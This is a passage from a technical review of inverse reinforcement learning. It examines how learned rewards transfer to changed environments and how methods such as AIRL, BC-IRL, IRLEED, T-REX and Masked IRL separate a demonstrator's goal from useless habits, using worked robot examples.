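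On the four-square map, letting the robot stand still in any square is enough to link all the squares. Suppose a reward gives 1 for reaching the goal and a bonus for each step that ends in B or C. If the robot has to keep moving forward, each bonus could be 0.5 and the demonstrated route would still be optimal while the wall stood. After the wall came down, the detour would yield 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.81 = 1.76, and the shortcut only 1. But if the robot can stand still, a bonus of 0.5 would make staying in C forever better than going to the goal. The demonstrator moved on, so each bonus can be at most 0.1. The detour then yields at most 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.81 = 1, so the shortcut is at least as good.

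Fu and colleagues also state that a reward can be safe in every environment only if it depends on the state alone. This claim looks too strong, since the recalculated reward in the table depends on two states and is safe everywhere. Using a state-only reward still makes sense in practice, because a learner can more easily assign a reward to a state it has visited than to a move it has never seen.

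A reward that leaves out actions can't penalize effort, which is the most natural reason not to wave an arm about. Leaving out actions also lowered AIRL's score in the original environment from 1,839.8 to 891.9 on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The losses on the other three standard tasks were smaller.

The theorem also covers the detour but not a habit, because it assumes that the demonstrator acts well under a true reward defined on states. A demonstrator who waves out of habit at a button with no sensor violates this assumption, so a learned reward for having waved can carry over to other buttons.

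### The maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state. AIRL recovered this reward when its learned reward depended only on the state, but recovered the advantage instead when the learned reward also depended on the action. When the researchers changed the transition probabilities, the state-only reward still led to the best policy, while the state-action reward led to a policy only slightly better than acting at random.

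The next experiment used a maze in which a point had to reach a target. The point had to go around the left side of a wall during training and the right side during testing. Only AIRL with a state-based reward reached the target consistently. Learners given rewards based on both states and actions followed the old path, which the wall now blocked, as did a policy copied over from GAIL.

In the last test, the researchers trained a four-legged simulated ant to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new learner trained on AIRL's state-based reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. It scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a learner trained on the true reward and −58.8 for the policy copied from GAIL. The old behaviour no longer worked in the maze, in this ant test, or in Gupta's test with a disabled ant. The removed wall is a harder case in one respect, because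 the old route still works but takes longer. A learner whose reward includes a small bonus for the old path could pass the maze test, where it can no longer collect the bonus, and still take the detour when a wall is removed.

Two later papers refine the conditions for transfer. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses AIRL's requirement on the environment in terms of matrix rank, with a discount factor close to 1. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a condition under which demonstrations in one environment are enough for the reward to transfer, provided the transition probabilities change only locally. Removing a wall is presumably too large a change, since a move that never reached the goal now always does.

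### New starting points and new goals

A changed environment can also keep the same physics but change where the learner starts or what it has to reach. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of transfer in *BC-IRL*. In their simplest task, a point moves across a plane to a target at the centre. They supplied four demonstrations of five steps each, together forming an X. AIRL and other maximum entropy methods learned a reward that was high along the X and low everywhere else.

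The recovered reward reflected the routes in the demonstrations. It was right about the goal, because the four paths met there, but it gave almost no guidance to a learner elsewhere on the plane. New learners trained on AIRL's reward from unfamiliar starting points ended 0.53 from the target on average, with a very large spread between runs. With three times as much training, the average distance fell to 0.08. Arora and Doshi's suggestion of extending the reward to new states is therefore harder to follow than it sounds, because a neural network has already assigned those states rewards that guide a learner poorly.

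Szot and colleagues' own method, BC-IRL, repeats three steps.

1. The learner improves its policy on the current reward by reinforcement learning.
2. The program measures how far the learner's actions are from the expert's in the demonstrated states.
3. It calculates how a different reward would have changed the learner, and adjusts the reward to bring the learner's actions closer to the expert's.

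The learner explores as it trains, so the reward has to be useful in places the expert never visited. On the plane, BC-IRL learned a reward that rose smoothly towards the centre from every direction, and new learners ended 0.04 from the target.

The researchers then gave 100 demonstrations of a simulated robot arm reaching for points inside a cube with sides of 0.2 metres. They tested the arm on cubes with sides of 0.25 (easy), 0.4 (medium) and 0.55 metres (hard). The table shows how often the arm succeeded.

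| Test | New learner with BC-IRL's reward | New learner with AIRL's reward | AIRL's original policy | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 96% | 89% | 86% |
| Medium | 100% | 94% | 57% | 56% |
| Hard | 76% | 34% | 38% | 35% |

On the medium test, both rewards transferred much better than the policies did, partly because the new learners could practise in the test setting and the old policies could not. On the hard test, learners trained on AIRL's reward did no better than cloning, even with that practice.

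These results support the claim that a learned reward can generalise well, but they provide little evidence about whether it avoids copying useless movements. BC-IRL adjusts the reward until the learner acts like the expert in the expert's own states. If the expert waves before pressing, the adjustment favours rewards that make the learner wave too. Szot and colleagues note that, in the original setting, their rewards lead learners to respect any constraints the experts followed.

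BC-IRL still did better when the plane contained an obstacle, although it had to learn a lopsided reward. A reward that leads learners around an obstacle works well while the obstacle is there, but it might keep steering them around the same spot after the obstacle is gone.

### Fitting the task instead of the data

Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that IRL focuses too much on explaining the demonstrations, which they call data alignment, and should aim for task alignment instead. They define a task as a division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward is aligned with the task if every acceptable policy scores higher under it than every unacceptable one.

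Whether a reward for waving is aligned then depends on which attempts the engineer accepts. Suppose a reward gives 1 for pressing the button and 0.5 for a first wave. If any attempt that ends with a press is acceptable, this reward is aligned, because every such attempt gets more than waving forever. If only pressing at once is acceptable, the reward is misaligned, because waving first gets 1.4 and pressing at once gets 1. Task alignment therefore excludes a useless movement only if the task definition already does.

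Zhou and Li's method, PAGAR, keeps a set of candidate rewards instead of choosing one. The expert does well under each candidate, though not necessarily as well as possible. PAGAR trains two policies, a learner and a second policy that maximizes the current reward. It searches the set for the reward with the largest performance gap between the two, then trains the learner to close that gap. The aim is to make the learner's worst shortfall across all the candidates as small as possible.

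This protects the learner against one bad reward, but it can also preserve a useless movement that loses little reward. Suppose the set contains the true reward and the reward that gives 0.5 for a first wave. Pressing at once loses nothing under the true reward and 0.4 under the other. Waving first loses 0.1 under the true reward and nothing under the other. The learner gets the smallest worst-case loss, 0.08, by waving first in 80% of episodes, because waving when it is useless loses less than skipping the wave when it matters.

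Zhou and Li's transfer test used ten demonstrations from a grid maze with one wall to train learners in mazes with more walls. The learner saw only a small area in front of it, and the walls moved in every episode. PAGAR did better than GAIL and two other imitation methods. The score was zero unless the learner reached the target, so the test again measured whether it could get there when old routes no longer worked. Zhou and Li expect their guarantees to apply most easily to tasks with a pass-or-fail outcome, but a detour that ends at the goal would count as a pass.

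### Choosing among the feasible rewards

When many rewards fit the demonstrations but lead to different behaviour in the new environment, someone has to choose what the learner will do. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare three ways to choose. An optimistic method picks any reward that fits and treats it as the right one. A cautious method minimises the worst possible loss. Lazzati and Metelli prefer a third method, which minimises the average loss over all the rewards that fit, within certain limits on their size.

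A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so the policy with the smallest average loss is also the best policy for the average reward function. This function can be computed exactly. If the expert is optimal, the function, after rescaling, gives a reward of 1 for the action the expert took in each visited state and 0 for any other action there.

Averaging over everything the expert might want gives a reward for doing what the expert did. With the wall gone, the detour earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 under this reward, and going straight ahead earns nothing. At the button, this reward is the same as the one Ng and Russell's margin criterion selected, apart from its scale and a constant.

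The result is similar for noisy demonstrators. Under the maximum causal entropy model, the average reward for an action is the logarithm of how often the expert takes it. For the demonstrator who waves 90% of the time, the average reward is 2.2 higher for waving than for pressing, which matches the value from the maximum entropy fit.

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate this on a 10-by-10 grid. The expert moved right for a few squares and stopped. In the new environment, they reversed the controls, so the action for moving right moved the agent left. The policy for the average reward repeated the expert's actions wherever it could, much like a policy designed to mimic them.

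They recommend the method for cases where the engineer has no further information, and they weight the rewards so that every policy is equally likely to be the one demonstrated. With that weighting, a reward for reaching the charger is no more likely, before the demonstration, than a set of separate rewards for each step of the route. Expecting the robot to take the shortcut requires one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, that rewards for reaching a destination are more common than rewards for each step along the way.

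### A different discount factor

The learner may also care more about the future than the demonstrator did. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if a method can't rule out shaping, it can't guarantee that its reward will work with a different discount factor. The button shows how badly this can go. Suppose a demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.9 presses at once and never waves. Setting the potential of the waved state to −1 gives a shaped reward with these values:

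| Action | Shaped reward |
|---|---|
| Press without waving | 1 |
| First wave | −0.9 |
| Later waves | 0.1 |
| Press after waving | 2 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing at once is worth 1 and waving first is worth 0.9, just as under the true reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of later waves is worth 0.1 ÷ 0.01 = 10, so the learner never presses and instead waves forever, a useless movement that the demonstrator never made.

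Engineers sometimes change the discount factor on purpose. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023; presented at AAMAS 2025), Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu found that IRL often works better with a lower discount factor than the expert's. A lower factor shortens the planning horizon, or how far ahead the learner looks. By their measure, a shorter horizon reduces the number of policies that some reward could make optimal, so the method is less likely to overfit a small set of demonstrations. But the learner also plans less well for distant rewards.

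They prove an upper limit on the total loss that reflects both effects, but it is very loose. With a true discount factor of 0.99 and an assumed one of 0.9, the planning part alone allows a loss of 90% of the largest possible value. The limit helps explain why an intermediate horizon can be best, but it doesn't predict which one.

Xu and colleagues tested the idea on four kinds of grid task, with ten random environments for each and a true discount factor of 0.99. They tried 20 lower discount factors, fitted a reward with each on 80% of the demonstrations, and kept the one whose reward best predicted the other 20%. The best discount factor was below 0.99 in all four tasks, for both Ng and Russell's method and maximum entropy IRL. It was high when data were very scarce, fell as data increased, and rose again as data increased further.

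All of these tests used the expert's environment, and the new states were ones the demonstrations hadn't covered. A shorter horizon can make a habit look more valuable. Lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the smallest reward that would justify the first wave from 0.1 to 0.5. Xu and colleagues found that, with plenty of data and a short horizon, Ng and Russell's method matched the expert's actions step by step. They connect this to earlier evidence that cloning can beat IRL when demonstrations are abundant. Their score measures agreement with the expert, so a learner would score lower for dropping a useless wave.

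## Information that separates the goal from the habit

To find out whether the wave matters, an engineer needs information beyond more recordings of the same demonstrator at the same button. It could be behaviour in a second environment, failed attempts, a ranking or a written instruction. Each can remove some useless movements, but most fail on a habit that appears in every demonstration.

### More environments and more experts

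Watching someone act in a second environment can rule out rewards that fit their behaviour in the first. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about a reward. One kind, such as uncertainty about the reward's scale, never goes away but does little harm. The other, which they call experimental unidentifiability, arises when two rewards lead to the same behaviour in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in another.

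A reward fits several environments only if it belongs to the feasible set of each. Amin and Singh prove that an engineer who can choose any transition probabilities needs only a small, logarithmic number of environments to remove the experimental kind of doubt. An engineer limited to a fixed list can do nearly as well by always picking the most informative environment next. According to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), most earlier work aimed only to mimic optimal behaviour in the environments at hand.

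This works well for a movement that doesn't delay the task. If a demonstrator presses the button with one hand and waves with the other, a bonus of any size for waving fits the behaviour. The engineer can then ask the demonstrator to use one hand for both, so that waving delays the press by a step. If the demonstrator presses immediately, the bonus can be at most 0.1, the value lost by waiting one step.

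A demonstrator with a firm habit will wave anyway, which rules out every bonus below 0.1, including the true bonus of zero. If the engineer makes the wave take three steps and the demonstrator still waves, the inferred bonus must be at least 0.271. Adding more environments can only remove rewards from the feasible set, so it cannot restore the true reward.

Rolland and colleagues extend the idea to experts who act with some randomness. One expert's action probabilities determine the reward except for shaping, which depends on an unknown value v for each state. If two experts pursue the same reward with different transition probabilities or discount factors, both of their formulas must give the same result:

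log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

There is one equation for each state-action pair and two unknowns for each state. The experts determine the reward up to an added constant exactly when the coefficient matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. This rank leaves only one degree of freedom.

Rolland and colleagues checked this with two experts on a grid of 100 squares. One expert's moves went to a random neighbouring square 40% of the time, and the other's 20% of the time. The condition held, and the recovered reward differed from the true one only by a constant.

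If the state includes something that no action affects, such as the wind, an engineer cannot identify the reward, no matter how many experts they observe. But they may not need to. On a windy grid with 400 states, demonstrations from four experts who faced different winds were enough to train an optimal learner for other winds.

These results assume that all the experts act well under one reward. A habit breaks that assumption, but the method may still return a reward that favors the habit. Suppose a demonstrator waves 90% of the time in two environments, and waving lowers the reward by 0.1 in one and by 5 in the other. A single maximum entropy fit to both gives waving a weight of about 6.4, between the 2.3 and 7.2 from separate fits. That weight is larger than either penalty, so waving is the best choice in both environments under the fitted reward.

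The joint fit is poor because it predicts waves 99.8% of the time in the first environment and 80% in the second. Someone who valued waving would do it less as the penalty for it rose, so the mismatch gives an engineer reason to suspect a habit. The mismatch doesn't prove that waving is a habit, because a taste for waving that grew with the penalty would also explain the data, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies.

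Adding more people doesn't help if they all share the habit, because the wave then looks like part of their common reward. Ovinnikov and colleagues' method has the same limitation.

### Demonstrators of differing skill

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) assume that all demonstrators share a true reward r, but that demonstrator i acts on r + εᵢ, where εᵢ is a personal bias that makes their idea of the goal slightly wrong. Another number, βᵢ, measures how reliably that demonstrator picks the better action. Their method, IRLEED, estimates r, εᵢ and βᵢ together and trains the learner on r alone, so it can leave out a movement that it attributes to a demonstrator's bias.

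The demonstrations don't determine how much of a movement to attribute to r and how much to the biases. Beliaev and Pedarsani warn that the method could set r to zero and explain everything with a different bias for each person. Their neural-network version discourages this by penalising the squares of the biases.

Suppose three demonstrators wave 70% of the time and a fourth waves 5% of the time. Overall, they wave in 54% of demonstrations, so ordinary maximum entropy IRL gives waving a net value of 0.15, and a learner that uses hard optimisation always waves. Fitting each demonstrator separately gives waving a net value of 0.85 for each of the first three and −2.94 for the fourth. With a light penalty and every βᵢ fixed at 1, the shared value is roughly the average of these four values, −0.10, so the same learner never waves.

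If all four demonstrators wave 90% of the time, each has a net value of 2.2. The penalty then favours biases of zero, and the whole 2.2 goes into the shared reward.

In gridworld tests with 121 combinations of bias and noise, IRLEED did 30.3% better than maximum entropy IRL on average. In Lunar Lander, with noisy, biased demonstrators, IRLEED scored 1.28 times as much as the best demonstrator, while the IRL method it builds on scored 0.68 times as much.

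These are large gains, but the simulated demonstrators suited the method. Beliaev and Pedarsani generated each demonstrator's bias at random, so the demonstrators shared no systematic mistake. They also give no guarantee that IRLEED will estimate the reward better than ordinary IRL.

### Failed attempts

An engineer can also collect attempts that went wrong. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, train a learner to match the feature totals of successful attempts and to move away from those of failed ones. Their reward adds together two weights for each feature. One comes from matching the successes, as in ordinary IRL. The other is

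failure weight = (the learner's total − the total in the failed attempts) / λ

If the learner collides less often than the failed attempts did, the weight on collisions is negative, which pushes the learner further away from them. λ starts high so that the failures don't affect training at first, and then it decreases.

In the button example, the failed attempts do not change how the trained learner behaves. Every attempt starts in the same state, and from there the learner must still match the totals of the successful attempts. If the failed attempts contain fewer waves than the learner makes, the failure weight favours waving, but the success weight shifts to cancel that effect. Once training has converged, the learner waves as often as the successful demonstrator.

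Failures are more useful in situations that the successes don't cover. In one simulated task, a robot had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. Ordinary IRL learned a reward that was flat around the obstacle, presumably because the successful robot kept away from it. The new method, which also used failed attempts, learned a low reward there. It kept its advantage when the researchers increased the number of starting states for successful demonstrations from 5 to 2,000 and left the failures at 5.

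Shiarlis and colleagues also recorded 47 runs in which an expert drove a telepresence robot towards a person while politely avoiding someone else. For safety, they used a simulator to produce 59 failures, in which the robot ran into people, followed them or stood next to them. Learners trained with both kinds of data did substantially better than those trained with ordinary IRL.

That comparison can't show whether the learner dropped any of the expert's habits. Nobody knew the true reward for polite driving, so the researchers first ran ordinary IRL on the 47 runs and treated the result as the true reward. If the expert always swerved a little too wide, the standard for judging the learners could include the swerve.

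### Ranked attempts

Rankings change what the reward has to explain. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, look for a reward that explains why some attempts are better than others, instead of one that makes all of them look good. Their method, T-REX, trains a neural network to assign a reward to each state. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of two attempts, the model's probability that B is the better one is

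P(B better than A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Training raises this probability for pairs in which someone ranked B higher. Reinforcement learning then trains a learner on the resulting reward.

The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. If both attempts contain one wave, the reward for waving cancels out. A demonstrator can therefore wave once in every attempt without giving the method any reason to reward waving. The all-zero reward fits any set of unranked demonstrations, but it can't explain why one attempt ranks above another.

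If every attempt contains one wave, however, the ranking also gives no reason to penalise it. The wave's reward then depends on how the network happens to generalise. To learn that waving doesn't matter, the method needs some attempts without a wave. Suppose attempts without a wave win half their comparisons with otherwise similar attempts with one. The fitted reward for waving is then ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, even if 90% of attempts include a wave. Maximum entropy IRL would give the same wave a net value of 2.2.

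If the attempts without a wave win 70% of the comparisons because they finish sooner, the reward for waving falls to −0.85. But if skilled operators wave and beginners don't, the higher-ranked attempts will contain more waves, and T-REX may learn to reward waving. Brown and colleagues show that the method can also learn from a beginner who improves over time, using the order of the attempts as a rough ranking. A habit the beginner picks up while improving would then look valuable.

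The researchers tested T-REX on Atari games and simulated robots, and its learners often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. For the robots, they saved a program's policy at regular intervals as it learned to run, recorded one attempt from each saved version, and ranked the attempts by true reward. The smallest test on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, used only the worst nine attempts.

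This is strong evidence that a learner can surpass poor demonstrators. It is weaker evidence about habits, because the later attempts improved on the faults of the early ones, while a habit would stay the same throughout. In the robot tests, the researchers also added a standard penalty for using the joints too forcefully. An engineer chose that penalty, and it discourages wasted effort, so efficient movement can't be attributed to the ranking alone.

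### Movements that only clear the way

A demonstration can require a movement that isn't part of the goal. *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) describes a cook who moves a box of crackers into a storage area and then puts a bowl on the stove. The cook may have wanted the crackers in storage, or may have moved them only because they were in the way of the bowl.

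The method follows objects in a video of the demonstration and outputs a list of goals, such as "the bowl is on the stove", instead of a numerical reward. When a move both achieves a possible goal and clears a path for a later move, the method scores each explanation g:

score(g) = exp(−(cost of the observed move) − (lowest cost of reaching g from where the object ended up) + (lowest cost of reaching g from where it started))

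A possible goal scores well if the observed move was an efficient way to achieve it. Suppose the shortest move that puts the box in storage is 3 units long, the shortest move that clears the bowl's path is 5 units long, and the cook's actual move is 5 units long and does both. Clearing the path scores exp(0) = 1. Storing the box scores exp(−2), or about 0.14, because the cook moved it 2 units further than storage required. With no prior preference between the two, the method leaves storing the box out of the goal. If the lengths of the two shortest moves were swapped, the method would conclude that the cook wanted the box in storage.

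Huang and colleagues designed 24 cooking tasks and recorded four demonstrations of each. In every task, an object blocked one of the steps, but moving it to a particular place was part of the goal in only some tasks. The table shows how often each method got the whole list of goals exactly right.

| Method | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Everything true at the end is a goal | 0% |
| Everything the cook achieved along the way is a goal, except steps towards later goals | 24% |
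| Best method that learned from training videos | 26% |
| Huang and colleagues' method without path clearing | 29% |
| Huang and colleagues' full method | 47% |

Reasoning about blocked paths clearly helps, but the full method still made at least one mistake in more than half of the cases. The researchers also gave one inferred goal to a robot in a real kitchen. The demonstrator had moved a sugar box out of the way, but the box blocked nothing in the robot's kitchen, so the robot cooked without touching it.

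The method would also ignore a wave with an empty hand, because a wave moves no object and isn't on the list of possible goals. But if a cook always puts the sugar in storage before starting, even when it isn't in the way, the method treats this habit as part of the goal. It also assumes that demonstrators move efficiently and try to make their intentions clear, which people with strong habits don't always do.

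### Instructions about what matters

People often find it easier to say what a task is for than to demonstrate it without quirks. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines demonstrations with written instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop".

1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the robot's surroundings. It marks each number in the state as relevant or irrelevant, and this list of marks is the mask.
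2. A neural network learns a reward by maximum entropy IRL, with the instruction as part of its input.
3. During training, the program randomly changes the irrelevant numbers and penalises the network if its reward changes too.

The penalty can remove even a steady habit if one number in the state records only the wave. In a simplified version, the fit subtracts λ × |w| from its score, where w is the reward for waving. For a demonstrator who waves 90% of the time, the slope of the unpenalized score at w = 0 is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so any λ of at least 0.4 keeps w at zero. If every demonstration contains a wave, λ has to be at least 0.5. With no reward for waving, discounting makes it better to press at once. Unlike a general preference for sparse rewards, this penalty doesn't affect the reward for pressing.

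The state that Hwang and colleagues used has 19 numbers, which describe the position and orientation of the robot's hand and the locations of a person, a laptop and a table. A wave of the robot's arm would change the hand's position, which the mask has to keep because the robot needs it to avoid the laptop. Masking this state can stop the robot from responding to the wrong object, but it can't separate a useless motion of the hand from a useful one.

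The researchers tested the method on a real robot arm carrying a mug, using 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, covering 50 preferences. They compared it with a method that received the same instructions but no masks. Regret, or loss of true reward, was 44.8% lower with masks from the language model and 59.4% lower with perfectly correct masks. In simulation, the method without masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well.

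To measure regret, the researchers used each reward to choose the best path from a set of test paths. The results show that the masks led to better choices among those paths, but they don't show whether a newly trained robot would leave out a movement that every demonstrator made.

The language model also made mistakes, and vague instructions led to more of them. In the table, "Share of kept numbers that were relevant" is lower when the model kept numbers it should have masked.

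| Instruction | Share of kept numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Vague, such as "Stay away" | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified by a language model | 71% | 88% |

Because of such errors, deleting the masked numbers worked poorly. A wrong mask does less harm under the penalty, because the network can still use the masked number if the demonstrations provide enough evidence that it matters.

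The clarification step could mistake a useless detour for part of the goal. A language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and looks for an instruction that explains the difference, even when the difference is only a habit. If a demonstrator says "Stay close" and habitually swings the arm past the person, the model might conclude that the robot should stay close to the person.

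### Demonstrations revised after inspection

In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano proposes that the demonstrator stop doing whatever the classifier uses to recognise a human. The demonstrator must first find out what that is. If the classifier is a weighted sum of features, the demonstrator may be able to read the weights. Otherwise, the demonstrator can try the task in different ways and see which attempts the classifier labels as human. The classifier then trains on the new demonstrations, and the process repeats.

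A large weight on waving would prompt the demonstrator to press the button without waving. The new demonstrations would not include the wave, so even behavioural cloning would produce an efficient learner. The demonstrator would also find out whether the wave was needed. If the button had a motion sensor, pressing it without a wave would fail, and the demonstrator could go back to waving.

However, Christiano recommends this step after the learner has tried and failed to fool the classifier. A learner that can wave will copy the wave and fool the classifier, so nobody will have a reason to revise the demonstration. The demonstrator can catch an easily copied habit only by inspecting the classifier earlier, while the learner still waves less often than the human.

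Some habits may also be hard to suppress. Christiano suggests that a program could search for a small change to the recorded behaviour that fools the classifier. This change might remove a movement that the person can't suppress. Someone would still have to check that the altered behaviour achieves the goal. He reports no experiment, so it isn't clear how many rounds people would need or how often they would recognise a habit from a classifier's weights.

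### What happens to a wave in every demonstration

The table assumes that the demonstrator waves before every press and that the button doesn't need it.

| Added information | What happens to the wave | Human judgement required |
|---|---|---|
| More environments or experts | Stays in the reward | That all the experts act well under the same reward |
| Differing skill (IRLEED) | Stays in the shared reward | That people's biases are personal and fairly small |
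| Failed attempts | Learner matches it | Which attempts failed |
| Ranked attempts (T-REX) | Gets no support from the ranking, but no penalty either | Which attempts are better |
| Reasoning about moved objects | Drops out if the hand is empty | Which outcomes could be goals |
| Instructions with masks | Drops out if the state records it separately and the mask is right | What the instruction should mention |
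| Revised demonstrations | Drops out if the demonstrator notices it and can stop | Whether the task still succeeds without it |

If the button had a motion sensor, some of the methods that drop the wave would make the learner fail. A language model given only the instruction "Press the button" might mask the wave, and the kitchen method would leave it out because no object moved. Rankings could teach the learner to keep a useful wave if some attempts lacked it, since those attempts would fail and rank lower. A demonstrator who tried pressing the button without waving would discover that the wave was needed before the learner failed.
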